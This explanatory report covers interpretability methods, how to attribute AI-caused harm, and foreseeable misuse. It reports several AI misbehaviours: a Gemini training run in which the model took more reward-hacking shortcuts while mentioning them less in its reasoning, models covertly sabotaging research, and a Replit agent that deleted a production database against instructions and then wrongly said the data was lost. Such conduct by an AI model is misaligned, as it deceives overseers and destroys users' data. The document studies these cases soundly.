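The refund shop could miss a defect this way. Its policy allows a refund if an item arrived broken or was returned within 30 days, but suppose the agent has wrongly learned to require both. If staff review only approved refunds for broken items that came back within 30 days, equal attributions will look reasonable. They would find the defect by removing one fact at a time, running each version several times and checking whether the agent still pays. This works well with two conditions, but the number of combinations doubles with each one added. Such tests also examine only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas researchers who can alter a network's internal values can look for causes inside it.

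### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for a label. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, so a map seemed right if it highlighted the bird in a photograph that the model had labelled "bird".

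Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until no learned weights were left. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. Their networks included Inception v3, which classified photographs, and smaller ones that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

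In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images so that they had no relation to the images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look very different for a network trained this way than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

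Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the label, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But a viewer could still make out the bird, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image, which keeps the bird's shape visible even when the gradients are noise.

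These results are old, and the networks were much smaller than current ones. The results are also narrower than some later accounts suggest. Hatherley and colleagues, for instance, say the study showed that after-the-fact explanations can look reassuring even for untrained models, but do not mention that some methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) is more exact, reporting that only two of the methods passed fully.

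Later researchers have used the test to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model built to produce its own saliency maps, which passed the test because they changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be reliable. It shows that the map depends on what the model learned, but the map may still mislead people about how the model uses the highlighted pixels. Hatherley and colleagues note that Adebayo and others found in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on a spurious pattern. Analysts would most want to find patterns of this kind, such as surgical ink in photographs of skin cancer.

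### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

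The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, such as age and number of earlier offences, and a neural network predicted whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant high or low risk. Each method ranked the seven facts by their importance to each prediction. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For these defendants, facts that ranked high in one explanation tended to rank low in the other.

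Another measure, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = number of shared top-k features / k

The methods looked somewhat better on this measure, but the measure was lenient. The researchers used the top five of only seven facts, and any two sets of five must share at least three, so the lowest possible score was 60%.

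Disagreement was worse for text. In explanations of how a model sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image) scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

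In a separate online study, 86% of responses about how to settle such conflicts described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no idea how to decide. That study and the interviews were small, and the models predate today's large language models. The problem remains, though, because the methods measure different things. For the same loan, LIME's 2/3 is the correct result of a weighted fit near the case, and the Shapley value of 1/2 is the correct average over orders. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong.

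*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much the methods disagree by making agreement one of the goals of training. That could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Shapley values and equally weighted LIME agree perfectly on the two loan rules, yet neither shows which rule the bank uses.

### Interpretability or proven accuracy

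The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also complains that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

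Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that claim to summarise a whole model, but weaker against a narrow statement about one case. The statement "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is much simpler than the model and can still be exactly true of it. Her remedy also has limits. Krishna and colleagues point out that complex models are often more accurate than simple ones, so a bank should train both kinds and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the simple one. A readable rule can also be a bad one, as was Robodebt's income averaging, which could be explained in a sentence.

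The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, put proven accuracy ahead of explanation. Hatherley describes a related view, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person may accept a system's output if the system has been shown to be reliable. If a model diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, they should defer to it even though they can't follow its reasoning.

It is hard to establish whether a model or a doctor is more reliable, and for which patients. A model may outperform doctors across the whole population but do worse than they do on people with a particular disease. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons to another. A model's accuracy alone may also be a poor guide to results on a ward, because those depend on how doctors use the model. Testing is still necessary, because an explanation can show how a model reached an answer without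 showing that the answer is right.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that after-the-fact explanations in medicine can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, just as people rely on experts whose explanations don't match how they reached a judgment. Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than without them. The maps made the radiologists more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

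Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also report contrary findings. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's answer uncritically, or made the team of person and machine less accurate. Another study found that explanations containing no information won about as much trust as real ones. They suggest making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it. The mixed results support using an explanation method where a trial has shown that it improves decisions, a narrower conclusion than their general defence.

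The comparison with human experts is less convincing. In his article on updates, Hatherley himself notes that human experts can answer questions about why their advice has changed, and that they affect fewer decisions than a widely used model. An example in the defence also shows the danger of a false reason. A manager who is worried about losing influence rejects a proposal and blames the budget. The budget may be a good reason for the decision, but the manager will still reject the proposal if an employee finds the money.

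In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that language models have removed Rudin's choice in many fields, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. Leonelli proposes using the language model to read text and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, to make the decision. For a benefits claim, experts would specify in advance how income, employment, residency and past contributions affect eligibility. The language model would extract these facts, and the network would calculate the result. A claimant could then challenge a particular fact or link.

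This design is untested, and Leonelli treats converting text to variables as an unsolved problem. The refund shop could try a simpler version, in which ordinary software applies the policy and the model only classifies whether an item arrived broken. Staff could then read the rule that produced a refusal, but they might still not know why the model classified the lamp as intact based on the words "the shade came off".

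### Does opacity itself cause harm?

Opacity often lets another defect go on causing harm. If the refund agent wrongly requires two conditions, that defect costs customers money, and opacity delays the repair. One way to separate the two is to imagine the same outputs with a full and accurate explanation attached. If the explanation would have led someone to correct the outputs, opacity was hiding a defect. Opacity can also protect the organisation responsible by making it harder to prove in court what caused a harm.

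Earlier cases suggest that complexity is less to blame than people often think. Critics understood Robodebt's defect years before the government stopped using the system. Researchers exposed the hospital algorithm's racial bias by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, without explaining how it produced any individual score. They needed medical records more than access to the model's workings, so secrecy about data may hinder such investigations more than a model's complexity does.

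Opacity can also cause harm when the system is right. Suppose a model recommends the best treatment and the doctor prefers another. If the doctor cannot find out why the model recommended something else, the patient may not get the best treatment, even though the model has no defect. An update that improves the model can cause similar harm while users still rely on what they learned from the old version.

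Opacity can harm a person even when the decision is correct. If a bank rightly refuses an applicant without giving a reason, the applicant does not know whether to earn more, repay a debt or apply elsewhere. Müller argues that people who ask "why?" in such cases want a justification as well as a cause, and that they cannot give informed consent to a use of their data that nobody can describe to them. People have an interest in fair treatment and privacy whatever the decision, so opacity can damage those interests even if a perfect explanation would not have changed the outcome.

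## Finding the cause of an output inside a neural network

Changing a system's input can show that a fact mattered to a decision, but not what the network did with that fact. Researchers with access to the network's internal values can investigate further, using some methods that only observe these values and others that change them (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). They might observe that a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, is active whenever the refund agent refuses a claim. But the neuron may have no influence on the refusal. To test whether it does, researchers change the neuron's value, keep everything else that feeds into the output the same, and see whether the output changes.

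### Activation patching

Suppose the refund shop uses a tiny network to send a claim to staff when the customer and the courier disagree about whether an item arrived damaged. Input a is 1 if the customer reports damage and 0 if not, and b is the same for the courier. The network has three neurons:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)

Output = h₁ − 2h₂

The claim goes to staff if the output is above 0.5. Nothing connects h₃ to the output.

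| Customer (a) | Courier (b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Goes to staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

An analyst wants to know why a claim with two reports of damage did not go to staff. Both h₂ and h₃ are 1 for that claim and 0 for all the others, so watching them can't show which one matters. Activation patching can. An activation is the value a neuron takes on a particular input, and patching copies it from one run into another:

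1. Run the network on a claim that only the customer reports as damaged, and record that h₂ is 0.
2. Run it on the claim with two reports, but replace h₂ with the recorded 0 and leave h₁ at 2.
3. The output is now 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, so the claim goes to staff.

Patching h₃ in the same way leaves the output at 0. So h₂ made a difference to this decision and h₃ did not.

One patch tests only one pair of inputs. Patching h₁ on the same pair gives 1 − 2 = −1, which leaves the decision unchanged. But h₁ is the only neuron that can send a claim to staff. The analyst would find this by taking a claim with one report and patching in h₁ from a claim with none.

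A patch can also create a state that never occurs in normal use. No real claim makes h₁ equal 2 while h₂ equals 0. The arithmetic in this network is simple enough to check, but in a large network such a state might activate a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers could then misidentify the mechanism.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

A circuit is a set of neurons and connections in the network that contains at least one path from input to output. Researchers look for a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. In the shop's network, h₁ and h₂ with their connections form a circuit with zero error.

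A circuit shows where a calculation could take place, but someone still has to work out what it calculates. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model in which each variable corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the result as changing that part. In a candidate model for the shop's network, X corresponds to h₁ and means "at least one report of damage", while Y corresponds to h₂ and means "two reports". The model sends the claim to staff if X is true and Y is false.

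To test the match, the analyst takes two inputs, copies a variable's value from one run of the simple model to the other, and makes the corresponding patch in the network. The interchange score for that variable is

Interchange score = pairs of inputs with matching results / all pairs of inputs

Across the 16 ordered pairs of the four inputs, matching Y to h₂ scores 16/16, while matching it to h₃ scores only 11/16, even though h₂ and h₃ always have the same value in normal use.

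### Many perfect explanations of one network

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to check almost every candidate explanation.

The researchers began with a network that had learned XOR, the rule in the shop's example, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers (those between input and output) of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those with zero error. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

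They also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for calculating XOR and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

One circuit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Researchers listed 24 valid interpretations of a single circuit in a network trained on XOR. One of its neurons takes two inputs, A and B. If the cutoff for "true" is 0.151, the neuron computes "if A then B", and if the cutoff is 0.397, it computes "not A", though both readings fit everything the neuron does.

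The researchers then trained networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping from an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

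These counts leave out some circuits, because the larger experiments skipped any that used more than about 70% of the network. They also make the problem look worse than it is, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. The more serious finding is that different algorithms can fit the same network perfectly.

Those were toy networks, but the problem also appears in larger ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that more than one group could be enough to produce an answer. Alternatives were common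 when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. This is a problem for investigating harm, because borderline cases may be the ones people dispute most often.

### What this does to "this is why the system did it"

Suppose the shop's engineers now connect h₃ to the output with the same weight as h₂:

Output = h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃

The network makes the same four decisions as before, but h₁ and h₂ now form one perfect circuit, and h₁ and h₃ form another. For a claim with two reports, patching h₂ to 0 gives 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, so the claim still does not go to staff. The decision changes only if both h₂ and h₃ are patched. An analyst who found only the circuit with h₂ might miss this and say that h₂ was why the claim did not go to staff.

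Real models contain similar backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled some components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, others took over.

A perfect circuit therefore supports the claim that its parts are enough to produce the output, but not that they alone caused it. If a patch that replaces one value changes the output, that finding holds however many circuits exist, although it doesn't rule out other causes.

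The choice of explanation matters most when someone has to rely on it as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the case of an organisation filing a circuit explanation as evidence, and finds that the explanation does not hold up under reasonable changes in the analyst's method. The competing circuits in this study were not interchangeable, unlike those found by another team, which differed only in their wiring and performed the same calculation.

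Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may be useful without being unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues argued this in 2024 when they defended their method against Makelov's criticism.

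The reply is convincing for an engineer who can test a repair and look for a backup if removing h₂ doesn't fix the problem. It is less convincing when a customer asks whether the agent refused a claim because of their name. If one circuit uses the name and another uses the return date, and both reproduce the refusal, the customer would get opposite answers depending on which circuit the shop consults. The shop would do better to change the name, then the date, then both, and report the result each time.

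Several explanations may be equally simple, so choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network or include a causal justification for any part left out.

### How readable are individual neurons?

Explaining an output requires knowing what the neurons in a circuit represent. Researchers have long considered many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

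Several findings from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to understand than this. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder can, without requiring a second model.

In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate, based on preliminary audits, was that another 7% or so have two related functions and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

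Cammarata thinks that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

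In a follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in one model. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

Research at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output is the same in both cases. The researchers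 also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Critics doubt how much this helps. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

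The number of neurons involved can also make an output hard to trace. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of their model while raising its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A 100-token refusal from the largest model would therefore involve almost 29 million activations.

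None of this work yet shows that researchers can reliably explain a single harmful output. Descriptions of what individual neurons respond to don't show how those neurons together produced an output. If the neuron for return deadlines is active when the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, the analyst still has to patch it to find out whether it contributed to the refusal. Averages can also hide the unusual cases that cause harm. A model's average error may barely change when researchers switch off weak activations, but one of those activations could have changed the decision in a particular case.

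The leading companies' models may differ from the open ones too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the methods work on non-public designs, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, found little use of these methods outside research and warned that people can mistake their own explanation of a network for its actual computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially trained models. It also reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. So far, neurons seem more useful for finding things to investigate than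 for establishing why a network produced an output.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than millions of activations, and it can affect the answer because the model processes it as it continues writing. But the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer or include something that had no effect.

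*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can report only a small part of its processing. Measuring and changing the model's internal values also revealed reasoning that did not appear in its output. Even a model trained to report everything it can might therefore give an incomplete account.

Training can make the account worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which examines a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Signs that the model was taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, became more common, but the model wrote about shortcuts less:

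| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number missing from the reasoning rose from 11 to 46 while the number mentioned there fell from 89 to 80.

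In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Written reasoning is still useful despite this result. Even at the end of the run, almost two-thirds of the shortcuts the model took appeared in its reasoning. A shortcut that appears there gives an investigator a strong lead, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model took none. The investigator should also find out whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning.

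When Anthropic investigated cases in which models covertly sabotaged research, it treated the models' written reasoning cautiously and also checked how their behaviour changed in similar runs. The refund shop could do the same. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because the return was late, staff can change the return date and run the request again. If the agent still refuses, either the date didn't matter or something else was also enough to cause the refusal.

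### What an assessor can claim

The table shows what each kind of evidence would allow the shop to say about a refusal.

| Evidence | Justified claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron is active whenever the agent refuses | The neuron helps predict refusals | It may have no effect on them |
| Changing a fact in the request reverses the refusal | The fact made a difference in this case | Other facts may have mattered too |
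| Patching an internal value reverses the refusal | The value made a difference in this case | The patch may create a state that never occurs in use |
| A circuit reproduces the refusals | These parts are enough to produce them | Other parts may also be enough |
| A simpler causal model matches the network under interventions | The model predicts the effect of the changes tested | A different model may match equally well |
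| A neuron has a clear description | The neuron is worth testing | The description may fail in an unusual case |
| The written reasoning gives a cause | The cause is worth testing | The reasoning may omit what mattered |

Circuits and simple causal models also need testing on cases that the analyst did not use to find them. *Certified Circuits* notes that an explanation can look faithful on the original cases and fail on new ones.

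The shop can change the facts in a request on its own, but to patch the model it needs access to the internal values, which the developer may not provide. Without that access, it may have to make a narrower claim than "the agent refused because the return was late". For example, it could report that the agent refused in all 20 runs when the return was on day 32, but paid in 19 of 20 runs after staff changed the date to day 12.

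## Foreseeing improper use and deployment

Some harms begin with the people who use or deploy a model, so they can't be explained by looking inside it. Much improper use follows patterns that a developer or deployer could have anticipated, even though it can look like one person's carelessness afterward.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the machine.

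Designers and managers commit abuse, which can lead operators into misuse and disuse. The operator in Tempe who watched television was misusing the car in this sense. Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one, without an effective measure against automation complacency, looks like abuse.

The University of Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020 may have been an example of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley's explanation of disuse partly fits this case. They argue that designers often choose an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, so false alarms far outnumber real ones. But switching off the alerts was a mistake only if they were useful, and nobody had measured whether they were.

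Operators can also make honest mistakes about when to use automation. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), they may not realise that they could do the task by hand, or may misjudge whether automation or manual control would work better.

### When the law and standards call a misuse foreseeable

Under product-safety rules, suppliers have long been expected to consider how people will actually behave. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) takes its general definition from a 1999 guide for writers of standards. The definition covers use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

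The EU AI Act's *Article 3* adapts this to AI. Its definition covers uses outside a system's intended purpose that can reasonably be expected, whether they result from human behavior or from interaction with other software, such as another AI system. The refund shop, for example, can foresee that customers might start sending their own AI agents to ask for refunds. Those agents might repeat a rejected claim fifty times in different words, which no human customer would have the patience to do.

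The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's advertisements, sales statements and technical documents, as well as its instruction manual. A developer that advertises a chatbot as a source of legal research would therefore struggle to argue that legal research was not an intended purpose. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art.

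ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise in cars even when no part is faulty, for instance because a sensor works poorly in bad weather. Foreseeable misuse can also trigger such hazards. The standard's examples include a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself, and one who thinks the automation is on when it is off.

The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". This exclusion covers more than malicious use. For example, a bored driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands, without meaning to hurt anyone. Because the act is deliberate, it may fall outside the standard, yet a car maker can easily predict it. A developer that considers only what the standard covers might leave such cases off its list.

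Four forms of improper use recur with AI: use beyond the purpose, over-reliance, lack of skill and excessive permissions.

### Face-recognition matches as grounds for arrest

Face-recognition software compares a photo of a suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most like the suspect's. The culprit may not be in the database, so police policies commonly treat a match as a lead to investigate, and using it as an identification is improper.

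Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals there. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, describe the case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back Williams's name. Detectives compared the picture with a photo of Williams by eye, thought the two looked similar and did not check whether she could have been in Maryland.

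Checking a facial recognition match by looking at the photos again adds little, because the software has already picked out someone who resembles the culprit. The same resemblance can mislead witnesses. Yu and Wessler report that at least seven wrongful arrests followed line-ups in which police placed the software's match among people who looked less like the culprit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match has an even chance of being right and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If witnesses pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance of guilt to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. But if they pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, it rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A detective who treats the line-up as independent evidence will therefore be far too confident.

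In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people known to have suffered wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States. The true number is at least slightly higher, because the ACLU's list of states with such arrests omits Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine documented cases as of March, so the total depends on what counts as documented. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistaken arrests stay hidden. The ACLU says that police in Williams's case did not tell the court they had relied on the software.

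Written warnings have not prevented these arrests. Osorio's complaint says that his local police department already allowed officers to use matches only as leads. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). To settle a lawsuit, Detroit adopted a more specific rule that bars its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. This rule is better than a general warning because it identifies the combination of evidence that misleads people.

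Better software would help too. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches for women, people of color, the young and the old, and this disparity is an algorithmic defect. But even an accurate system will return a lookalike if the culprit's photo is missing, so the police would still have to check the match.

### Invented cases in court filings

In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. He had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The case got worldwide publicity, but by late 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about material invented by AI.

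Language models produce false citations partly because grading answers as right or wrong encourages them to guess. Lawyers use the models improperly when they file those citations without checking them. Readers normally take a citation as a sign that somebody has found and read the case, but a language model can produce a name, court and date for a case that doesn't exist. Because many of the model's citations are real, a lawyer who checks a few and finds them sound may stop checking.

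Asking the same model to confirm its answer is a poor check, since whatever caused the mistake may also cause the model to confirm it. Looking the case up in a legal database takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on the model. A developer could build that step into the product by displaying a citation only if it links to a case in the database. This would block invented cases, but a lawyer would still have to read the real ones to find any that the model describes wrongly.

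### Medical advice from chatbots

People can also get poor results from a capable model without ignoring any warning, because they don't know what to tell it or which parts of its answer matter. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

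| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms in their first message, and they sometimes failed to pick up a relevant condition that the model had named. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described much the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, one got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got correct advice to seek emergency care.

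The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. But the gap is too wide to assume that a model's own score predicts how well its users will do. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, played by a language model, but these did not predict the failures of real people. They recommend testing with human users before release.

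The participants used the chatbots as most people would, so it would be odd to blame them. If a company offers the public a medical chatbot whose results depend on users knowing what a doctor would ask, the improper step is deploying it. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on the social network X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database, the live copy that holds real records, after he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The database contained details of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

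The agent's mistake was a defect, but the agent could destroy live records only because it had permission to. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent making the same mistake would delete only test data.

Lemkin's instruction, like a refund limit written in a prompt, only made a harmful action less likely. Removing the agent's permission to take that action would have made it impossible, and this difference matters more as the number of actions grows. An agent that wrongly tries to delete something once in 10,000 actions will do so about every 20 days if it takes 500 actions a day. If its account cannot delete anything, those attempts will only produce error messages.

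People give agents too much access because it is easier and the risk is not visible until something goes wrong. An administrator's key works at once, while a key with narrower permissions may take an afternoon of trial and error. A deployer can foresee this and make the narrower key the default, with an expiry date on any temporary extension of access.

### Does human review help?

Companies often respond to these problems by having a person approve what the system does. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion too much weight compared with other evidence, can weaken this safeguard. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion or miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

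Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

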